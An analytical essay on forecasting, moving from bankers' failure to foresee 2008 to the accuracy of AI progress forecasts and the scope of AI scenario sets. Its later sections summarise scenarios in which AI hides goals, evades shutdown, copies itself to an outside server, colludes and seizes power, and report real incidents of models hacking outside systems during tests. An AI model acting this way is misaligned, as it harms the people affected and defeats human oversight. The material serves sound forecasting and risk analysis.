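The scenario planners Wilkinson, Flowers, Kupers and colleagues (2009) wrote in *Beyond the Financial Crisis* that many banks and regulators had scenarios of a financial crisis, but that these failed to raise the alarm. They suggested that the triggers may have been too familiar and that there had been "no market" for uncomfortable knowledge.

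Haldane gave an example of what this meant inside a bank. Some years before the crisis, the Bank of England and the FSA invited banks to a series of seminars on stress testing. At the first one, officials learned that the banks were testing only very modest shocks. When they asked why, one banker said that nobody had any incentive to run a severe test and show it to management. The banker explained that if a severe shock came, the people who ran the test would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway.

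This is one remark at one meeting, but other evidence from Haldane supports it. When the authorities later asked banks to calculate the effects of a severe downturn, some replied that a new test would take months. Haldane concluded that banks had used stress tests to satisfy regulators rather than to manage risk, and called the tests "regulatory camouflage".

His account could be true despite the evidence that bankers believed their own forecasts and invested their own money in mortgage funds. Executives may have been sincerely optimistic because the staff who could have corrected them had no reason to try.

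Haldane also blamed "disaster myopia", the habit of treating a danger as less likely the longer it goes without happening. British rules required banks to test themselves against the kind of bad year that comes once in 25 years. In the worst of the 25 years before 2007, the economy shrank by 1.4%. In records that go back to 1857, the typical once-in-25-years fall was 3.8%. A bank could therefore follow the rule and still prepare for little more than a third of the shock implied by the longer record.

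Haldane wanted the authorities to design the scenarios in future, partly because he thought they should be less prone to this myopia than banks. But earlier in the same speech, he had said that officials were just as likely to suffer from it.

### Could anyone have worked out the odds?

*A mismatch between aspirations and reality*, a conference talk by researchers who build computer models of feedback, called the scale of the 2008 crisis "eminently foreseeable" and asked why their own field had given no warning. This is weak evidence that the scale could have been foreseen, because many things seem foreseeable to people who already know they happened.

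Robin Greenwood, Samuel Hanson, Andrei Shleifer and Jakob Sørensen give better evidence in *Predictable Financial Crises*, a study of crises around the world since the Second World War. When credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly over three years, the chance that a financial crisis would begin within the next three was about 40%. When neither had grown rapidly, it was about 7%. Lehman's analysts, in the middle of a boom, gave their house-price "meltdown" a 5% chance. A fall in house prices is not the same as a financial crisis, but 5% looks low for any serious downturn after several years of rapid growth in both credit and house prices.

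The 40% rate that Greenwood and his colleagues found is also a useful check on Borio and Lowe's signal. In Borio and Lowe's sample, a crisis began in about 3% of years in any one country, so a country picked at random had roughly a 9% chance of a crisis within three years. If the signal catches 73% of crises and raises a false alarm 1% of the time, more than four in five of its alarms should be followed by a crisis, which is twice the 40% rate. The signal probably did so well partly because Borio and Lowe chose its thresholds to fit 15 crises they already knew about. Greenwood and his colleagues also had an advantage, since their data included 2008.

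Others doubt that anyone can give useful probabilities for such events. Spyros Makridakis, Robin Hogarth and Anil Gaba collected forecasts that leading figures in finance and economics had made just before the crisis, and these turned out to be completely wrong. Goodwin and Wright's *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* cites this collection and examines why such forecasts fail. It first distinguishes predicting an outcome from knowing its probability. Nobody can predict the winning numbers in the British national lottery, for example, but each set is known to have a 1 in 13,983,816 chance. For planning, an event is predictable if people can attach a reliable probability to it, even a tiny one, because they can then decide how much to spend on preparing for it.

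Goodwin and Wright think that forecasters usually can't assign reliable probabilities to rare, damaging events. There may be too few similar past events, or the system may have changed since then. Forecasters may choose a statistical model that makes extremes look impossible, or mistake a correlation for a cause. They may also misjudge probabilities because some events come to mind more easily than others, or look at the problem from only one angle. Goodwin and Wright reviewed methods including statistical models, expert judgement, prediction markets and scenario planning, and found fundamental weaknesses in all of them. They recommend that organisations protect themselves against bad events without trying to predict them, and make people challenge their own thinking.

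Much of this applies to 2008, but their first objection is weaker than it looks. Banking crises are rare in any one country, but dozens have occurred around the world since the Second World War. An analyst who asked how often credit booms end in a crisis had plenty of cases to learn from, but American house prices since 1972 provided none. Goodwin and Wright themselves describe how people neglect such comparisons. In one survey, more than 80% of new business owners put their chance of success at 70% or higher, although only about a third of new businesses survive.

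Their point about changed systems is stronger. Earlier runs had mostly been on deposits, but the run of 2007 was on commercial paper and other short-term debt, so a study of past crises could have shown that trouble was likely without showing what form it would take. It could not have given a date either. The odds of a boom ending in a crisis within three years are only 40%, so acting on every alarm is expensive. In 2006, a careful analyst could have said that a crisis was several times more likely than normal, but probably not that one would begin in August 2007.

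### Critical slowing down

Some researchers have looked for a warning sign that doesn't depend on any theory of banking. As a system nears a tipping point, it often recovers increasingly slowly from small disturbances. Ecologists and climate scientists have observed this "critical slowing down", for example in lakes about to turn from clear to murky.

In Hamilton's equation, φ is the share of a disturbance that carries over from one period to the next. After four periods, 6% of a disturbance is left if φ is 0.5, and 66% is left if φ is 0.9. When φ is high, new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded, so the series swings more widely. If the noise has variance σ², the series has variance σ²/(1 − φ²), which is about 1.3σ² when φ is 0.5 and 5.3σ² when φ is 0.9. An analyst would therefore watch for φ rising towards 1, and the swings growing with it, before the average jumps.

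In a 2016 paper, Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues looked for this pattern in three American and two European share indices before the major crashes of the past century. Price swings grew before the crashes, but the markets did not become slower to recover from disturbances. The researchers concluded that markets can crash while still far from a tipping point if random shocks become strong enough, much as a wave can capsize a boat that is stable in calm water.

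Growing swings in share prices could still serve as a warning, but they also occur without a crash, and a share index is a poor guide to whether banks can borrow. In 2007 this signal would probably have come late. In its outlook that January, the FSA listed unusually low volatility among its worries, seven months before lenders abandoned commercial paper.

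## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Forecasts of AI progress are better documented than warnings of a crash before 2008. Since 2016, several groups have asked experts for forecasts tied to specific dates and published them before anyone knew the outcomes. Most of these experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, exams and programming, in some cases by decades. Forecasts of what machines would do in the physical world or in ordinary work have more often overestimated the pace of progress.

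### Mathematics ahead of schedule

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, and her colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports the dates by which the researchers' combined forecasts gave AI an even chance of reaching each of 32 milestones. The forecast for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, was about 34 years, or 2050. The forecast for routinely coming up with and proving, without help, theorems that top mathematics journals would publish was about 43 years, or around 2059.

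The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the first scores from the institute's 2022 tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics answered 172 questions. The outcomes of 38 are now known. Four of these were tests of AI: the MATH benchmark of competition problems, the MMLU benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, the QuALITY benchmark of questions about long texts, and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad for school pupils. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

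| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The median superforecaster expected the olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. Across the four outcomes, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%, so the experts did better, though not well. The tournament's four misses are closer to one large miss than to four independent ones, because the same general improvement in language models lay behind all four outcomes, and anyone who underrated it on one question would probably underrate it on the rest.

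In autumn 2026, AI went much further in mathematics than olympiad problems. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven. In November, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

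On a strict reading, AI may still not have reached the 2016 survey's milestone for research. The survey question required AI to think of the theorems as well as prove them, and OpenAI's model worked on problems that people had posed. But most of what the question describes is proving theorems, and AI did that about thirty years earlier than the researchers expected.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022 and 2023. The 2,778 researchers who answered in 2023 gave even odds that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. But the even-odds date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, but a change of wording moved the answer by 69 years. Surveys like this are a fair guide to which way opinion is moving but a poor guide to when anything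 will happen.

### How long a task can AI finish?

Other forecasters have simply extended a trend line. The best-known one comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives AI agents the same tasks, and fits a curve to each agent's success rate as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long an AI can work alone. It estimates a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

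METR estimated in March 2025 that the horizon was doubling about every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. After METR added longer tasks to its tests the following January, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) described growth during 2025 as consistent with the historical trend. A blog post about the same update, *METR Time Horizons*, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months. Starting from GPT-5, fifteen months of growth would bring the horizon to about 10 hours at the slower rate and 41 hours at the faster one.

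The faster rate seems to have been right. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand, and the new tasks allow only a rough comparison with older figures. METR had already said that its earlier tests were unreliable above 16 hours.

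*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the normal difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is equivalent to four or five months of progress at the current pace. Forecasts of the growth rate can therefore be scored quite well, but a forecast such as "40 hours by November" is hard to score to the month.

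Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so some of the early growth in horizons required relatively little improvement in the models. Growth did not slow once models passed 30 minutes, as one might have expected from this pattern.

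*METR Time Horizons* also forecast a slowdown, in 2026 or 2027, but for a different reason. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Companies could raise spending on it very quickly only while it was a small part of their budgets. The slowdown had not come by November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

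The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel on the same subject. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, whose answers the institute compares with those of the general public. Superforecasters also take part. In the round from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon because it requires a higher success rate. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos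 model.

A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months is one doubling every seven months, almost exactly METR's old trend. The panellists may have used that trend or matched it by chance, but their forecast was nearly overtaken in three weeks. Starting from the Mythos figure, doubling every seven months would give almost 7 hours by the end of December, and doubling every 3.6 months would give about 14.

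The panellists also expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. The median expert gave AI a 50% chance of reaching an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks by 2030, while the median superforecaster gave the same odds by 2028 and the public by 2037. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 would mean one doubling every two and a half to three years. The 2026 and 2030 figures are separate medians, so together they may not match any one person's forecast, but METR has never measured growth nearly that slow.

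Progress also seems to have outpaced a narrower forecast. Models usually do better when they write out their reasoning, and safety researchers want to know how hard a task a model can manage without doing so, since people can't read unwritten reasoning. The forecast had models reaching 7 minutes on this measure in 2028, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra past that mark by September 2026. The estimate is shaky because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the analysts had to invent ten longer ones and assume that it would fail them all.

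### Forecasts that were too fast

Grace's 2016 survey also contains errors in the other direction. The researchers surveyed were decades too slow in their forecasts about theorems, but they gave even odds that within about six years a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a worker in a clothes shop. No robot could do so in 2022.

Chief executives have made worse forecasts. Elon Musk told investors in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the next year, but it had none in 2020. Musk was promoting his own company, so his forecast is weak evidence of how well forecasters do when they are trying to be accurate.

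The 2022 tournament is better evidence. Its participants underestimated AI but overestimated green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecasts were $4.50 for superforecasters and $3.50 for experts. So the participants were not too cautious about technology in general. They may have underestimated how long it takes to build and run equipment and overestimated the obstacles to software, but a handful of questions can't establish that.

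The sharpest dispute is over how AI performs at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on tasks inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's, and figures from the scenario AI 2027 were more than 100 times as long. Naam also found that the gap widened between June and October. OpenAI's own report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents independently completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That is fast improvement, but on tasks much shorter than a work week.

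Naam's comparison is partly unfair, since his extrapolated horizons are estimates converted into METR's units from scores on other tests, not direct measurements. METR's tasks also differ from work inside a company in ways that METR had described long before. They are self-contained, a computer can check the results, and the people METR times start without prior context, like a new hire, whereas work inside a company depends on knowing the company. METR had also said explicitly that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do eight hours of a professional's job, so the mistake lies mainly with forecasters who read the chart as a measure of work.

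Tests that resemble work support Naam's main point. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two judgement tasks in METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from the group's own work. None of them, including the two models with the highest benchmark scores in the world, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

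### A break, or a trend that people discounted?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a break in the trend of AI progress. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the record on each of four measures, then checked how well each curve predicted the following months. On three measures, the best predictor was a pair of separate straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering and first appeared in September 2024. Reasoning models started from a higher level than older models and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no change, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for it.

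This looks like a regime shift, because there was a location shift in the yearly gain that has already lasted two years. But Epoch's researchers could not rule out a smoother acceleration with no single break, because several curves that bend steadily upwards predicted almost as well.

We can use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to estimate how far off a forecast would be if it missed the shift to reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gained 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and 14 among reasoning models. The best non-reasoning model scored about 133 in September 2024. Someone who extended the older trend from there would have predicted about 145 for November 2026, while someone who started a new trend from the first reasoning model would have predicted about 167. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, which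 Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The first forecast would have been 29 points too low and the second 7 points too low, which is about half a year of progress at the reasoning models' rate.

Those last 7 points may be a sign of a second acceleration. Anthropic's previous record, set in June, was about 162.5, so its record rose 11.5 points in five months, a rate of nearly 28 points a year, or twice the trend. But two scores are weak evidence of a trend, and a single strong model could account for the gain.

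The 2024 break does not explain all of the tournament's misses. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 86% on MMLU in March 2023, eighteen months before the first reasoning model, so forecasters who were surprised by that benchmark had underrated the older kind of progress. On a related question, the cost of training the largest models, teams that argued for low figures said that costs had been stable at around $10 million for some years, that faster growth was unsustainable, and that big companies were cutting back. Costs kept rising. These teams gave reasons why an existing trend would stop, and the panel's expectation of a slowdown after 2026 looks similar. The systems that won the olympiad gold, however, were reasoning models, so the 2024 break may explain that miss.

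Simple extrapolation did well in the tournament. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to look slightly better than assuming no change but not better than extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The result is therefore about forecasting in general and does not show that extrapolation beats expert judgment on AI. Assuming no change would have been very inaccurate on the AI benchmarks.

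Straight-line extrapolation outperformed the alternatives at forecasting AI time horizons in 2026, provided it used the recent growth rate. On Epoch's index, it outperformed them within each period but did much worse than they did across the break in the trend.

The change also affected only some kinds of task. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can immediately check an answer, as it can with a program or a formal proof. Epoch's three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and the models in METR's study were weakest at designing tests and weighing arguments, which nobody can grade automatically. A forecaster who applied a single trend to every task would have underestimated progress on proofs and overestimated how quickly AI would affect jobs, and forecasters as a whole made roughly these errors.

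### Outside the range, and quick to revise

In August 2026 Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, updated a model of how fast AI would speed up its own development. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was making progress. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, they had given this less than a 4% chance.

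Within five days of METR's report, everyone in Daniel Kokotajlo's group of forecasters had moved their dates earlier. They now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously put even odds on this happening before 2029. In one method, they kept only the runs of the old model that matched the new speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. Adding a second condition, that AI's contribution in May had been 1.2 times, gave a later date.

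These forecasters revised quickly, which is usually good, but they all relied on the same document, and its readers can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The size of the speed-up is also uncertain enough to change the verdict. If 80% of the speed-up is due to AI, a doubling implies a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8), but METR's lower figure of 1.3 implies only about 1.2, which would have been much less surprising. Mowshowitz reached his view within four days, and his *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) described the acceleration as what "has been obviously happening". The jump in Epoch's index provides some independent support, since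 anyone can run most of its benchmarks.

A week after METR's report was published, Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that he now expected AI to take over AI research much sooner than he had believed. He changed his view less on whether progress would then keep accelerating by itself, because a shortage of computing power for experiments might still hold it back. He argued that METR's finding rules out the strongest version of that worry, since progress has already doubled in speed without being held back by a shortage, but that a shortage could still slow progress later.

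The standing panel has moved more slowly. It rates AI's likely effect by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expert's expected score rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their first answer. Superforecasters, who had scored worst on AI in the tournament, moved the most, as one would hope.

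The panel's answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Some questions ask members to predict what the panel itself will later judge, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after critics pointed out that it had misdescribed answers to one of these. The question on artificial general intelligence (AGI) is of the same kind. Members predict when most panellists will agree that a commercial system outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. After allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the overall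 chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

Lifland and his colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their date is some thirty years earlier than the panel's, and wording does not explain the gap, because their definition is at least as demanding. Past accuracy does not settle who is more likely to be right, because people who did well on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament were just as worried about long-term risks as people who did badly. Part of the gap exists because the panel answered in the spring, before the October manuscripts, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and METR's report.

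## Which breaks do current AI scenario sets include and leave out?

It is fair to judge AI scenario sets by the same test as those from before 2008, which is whether a set includes the break, makes it central to a story and follows its consequences.

Four influential scenario sets come from the OECD, the British government, the World Economic Forum and the AI Futures Project, where Lifland and Kokotajlo work. All four include a scenario in which AI improves very fast, and two include one in which people lose control of it. On that central question they do much better than Shell and the National Intelligence Council did on banking. They do less well on events around the technology. Five such events happened in 2026, and no set contains all of them. AI solved famous open problems, models broke into real companies' systems during tests, the American government made a company withdraw released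 models, a laboratory postponed training its next model, and AI shares fell sharply.

### Four ways to divide the future

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, wrote four scenarios for the OECD, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. They interviewed nine experts, most of them academics, and a larger OECD expert group reviewed the scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues rated AI on nine abilities, from language to handling objects, using a scale on which 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each ability. If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 score the same. If it accelerates, they score 5 on everything except the two physical abilities, where they score 4. Each scenario has two variants, such as a world where AI masters digital work but remains poor at physical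 tasks. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of AI risks by a large group of experts, presented the same four scenarios, according to a summary by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins.

The British set has more dimensions. In 2023 the government's science advisers and more than 70 experts built scenarios from five uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, how safe it is and how widely people use it. Two extremes for each gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The planners removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) updates that set and adds job losses as a sixth uncertainty. AI progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but in Open Frontier, models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best ones, which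 spreads both the benefits and the misuse. Progress continues in Augmented Growth, where workers adapt, and in Transformation Economy, where large numbers of office workers lose their jobs. In Take-Off, AI surpasses human experts at almost everything from 2029.

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy*, a white paper from January 2026, uses the scenario axes method. Its axes are the pace of AI progress and how ready workers are for it. Fast progress leads to Supercharged Progress if workers have the right skills and to the Age of Displacement if they don't. Gradual progress leads to the Co-Pilot Economy if they have the skills and to Stalled Progress if they don't. The Forum drew on chief strategy officers and other experts, and recommends "no-regret" strategies, which should help in every scenario.

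AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a single detailed story with two endings. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI to speed up its own research while China tries to catch up. In late 2027 evidence emerges that the company's newest AI is working against its makers, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to race on or slow down. Each ending follows one of those choices. Kokotajlo led the project after leaving OpenAI in 2024. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the story, says he thinks Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026 could pass for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history.

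The sets are less independent than they look. The British planners thank Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, as one of their outside experts. The OECD interviewed Jonas Sandbrink of Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped build the British set, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report. The British and OECD descriptions of AI in 2030 share whole phrases. The OECD, the British planners and the AI Futures Project all relied on METR's time horizons. If these planners agree, it may be because they have read and advised one another, as Ged Davis advised the National Intelligence Council.

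### What the planners hold fixed

Hobbs and colleagues gave each scenario one rule for growth and kept it until 2030. They projected METR's time horizon for software tasks forward from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. If progress continues, the horizon doubles every seven months. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and if it accelerates, each takes 10% less time. If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once and then stops growing. The table applies these rules from GPT-5's release in August 2025. The figures for 2030 are the OECD's, converted from days of 24 hours into hours of human work.

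| OECD scenario | Horizon in November 2026 | Horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | About 4.5 hours | About 4.5 hours |
| Progress slows | About 8.5 hours | About 48 hours |
| Progress continues | About 10 hours | About 580 hours |
| Progress accelerates | About 11 hours | More than 730 hours |

The scenarios differ widely by 2030 but only slightly in the first year, and AI progress outpaced all four in that year. The Government Office for Science cites a METR estimate of a 12-hour time horizon for February 2026, when the OECD paper came out. By November the horizon was about a work week, according to a second-hand report of METR's update, or 3.6 times the figure for the fastest scenario. METR's estimates are uncertain, but the error is probably smaller than that gap. The experts the OECD interviewed had mostly expected something between the slowing and the continuing scenarios.

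Hobbs and colleagues admit that their 10% is "relatively arbitrary", and the result depends heavily on it. If the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 7 ÷ 0.1 = 70 months, so the horizon would become infinite in 2031. With 30%, the total is 7 ÷ 0.3, or about 23 months, which points to 2027. They calculate that with 3%, AI would reach the level of their fastest scenario in 2034.

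But a better percentage would not have been enough, since even 30% would have given a horizon of only about 17 hours in November 2026. The growth rate seems to have jumped to a doubling every 3.6 months instead of rising gradually. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then plateau, but none of their scenarios changes course partway through. Their historical comparisons are the speed of passenger aircraft, the discovery of antibiotics, the power of computer chips and the cost of DNA sequencing. All four are curves that bend or continue, not crashes or political shocks.

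Hobbs and colleagues address this criticism in the paper, describing the projections as illustrative and the scenarios as broad classes that don't cover every plausible future. This is fair, and someone who read only the verbal descriptions would have had warning of very fast progress. But planners are likely to copy the numbers into a spreadsheet.

The British planners excluded any action by their own government because a department can't use a scenario to test a policy that the scenario already includes. They also treated several trends as nearly certain, including better AI, wider use of it and continued competition between the United States and China. Even their lowest capability score means systems "substantially more capable than those available today", so the British set has no equivalent of the OECD's stall. That was probably a good decision, since by early 2026 the horizon had already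 passed the level at which AI stalls in the OECD's scenario.

Other supposed certainties also conflict with the scenarios. One of the planners' key findings is that a few companies will go on dominating the best AI, but in Open Frontier many companies and countries compete for the lead. The planners also expect AI to become the main source of British productivity growth, but it adds little to the economy in Slow Burn and reduces growth in Transformation Economy. Shell's planners had the same problem when they treated globalisation as certain, which conflicted with their Flags scenario.

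The Forum's grid varies only two factors. A war over Taiwan, a ban on new data centres and a technical dead end would all count as gradual AI progress, though an employer would need a different plan for each. The Forum's strategies are "no-regret" only if its four scenarios include the events an employer might regret not preparing for, even though the paper covers only jobs and belongs to a series on the global economy.

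AI 2027 fixes the most assumptions, because both endings share the same history until late 2027. In that history, AI speeds up AI research and the race with China leaves little time for caution. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the supporting forecast, expected AI to take about three times as long to surpass the best human programmers as the AI Futures forecasters did. That would be six years if the main estimate is two. A set of scenarios could have included both speeds as separate stories, but in AI 2027 the slower one is in the background research.

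### The most extreme cases

AI 2027 traces the consequences of its break furthest. In the racing ending, OpenBrain's AI cooperates with its Chinese counterpart, gains control of the economy and the armed forces, and kills almost all of humanity with biological weapons around 2030. In the slower ending, the company gets its AI under control, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power. The scenario describes each step from the company's decision to either result, so readers can dispute any of them.

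In the British Take-Off scenario, an AI system has developed hidden goals in training, and its operators explain away the signs because they are in a race. By 2030 it controls critical systems. Unemployment is above recession level while the economy grows as fast as it did after the Second World War. The planners describe the effects on jobs, inequality, education and war in some detail, but the scenario ends before the worst harm. They mention only in a short outlook to 2040 that the AI could attack infrastructure or, in the most extreme case, threaten human existence. A department that planned for Take-Off would therefore have little detail about the catastrophe itself.

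They also leave out how job losses would affect banks. In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, only half the people whom AI replaces find new work, and many of those accept lower pay. The British planners consider the effects on consumer spending, taxes and welfare, but not on the banks that have lent these people money for their homes. The Federal Reserve's 2007 simulations of falling house prices had the same gap. The planners do say that they need more economic modelling.

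The OECD's most extreme case is superintelligence, AI that outperforms the most capable people at most or all tasks. It is a variant of the accelerating scenario and takes up less than a page. Hobbs and colleagues describe what such AI could do and how developers might build it, but not how it would affect governments, workers or safety. They left consequences out of every scenario to provide a baseline to which others could add them. The governments that most need help imagining the consequences therefore have to work them out themselves.

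The Forum's worst case is the Age of Displacement, in which AI advances faster than workers can retrain. The scenario centres on a break in the labour market, but it is milder than the extremes in the other sets because people remain in charge of the technology.

### Famous problems, break-ins and a withdrawal

The OECD and British planners were right about where AI would do best, but their dates were too late. Hobbs and colleagues expected the fastest progress on tasks with easily checked answers, such as mathematics. In their scenarios, AI reasons like a researcher in mathematics and science by 2030 if progress slows, and outclasses experts in many fields if it continues. In the two British scenarios where progress continues, AI far outperforms mathematicians by 2030. AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, more than three years before 2030. Readers of either set would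 have expected such a result, but probably not so soon.

The break-ins are a harder test because they depended on how AI behaves as well as what it can do. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) describes a similar case.

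The British planners had come close to this a few weeks earlier. In Open Frontier, operators sometimes lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources, evade shutdown and cause outages. In Take-Off, a leaked memo suggests that the leading AI has tried to copy itself to an outside server. But the set leaves out the combination that came true. In the two scenarios where AI keeps improving at its recent pace, security scores 4 and 5 out of 5, and AI generally does what its operators intend. Security is poor only in scenarios where progress has slowed or taken off. In their notes on how the uncertainties interact, the planners write that safety measures tend to lag behind capability, which makes fast progress with poor security the natural combination to expect.

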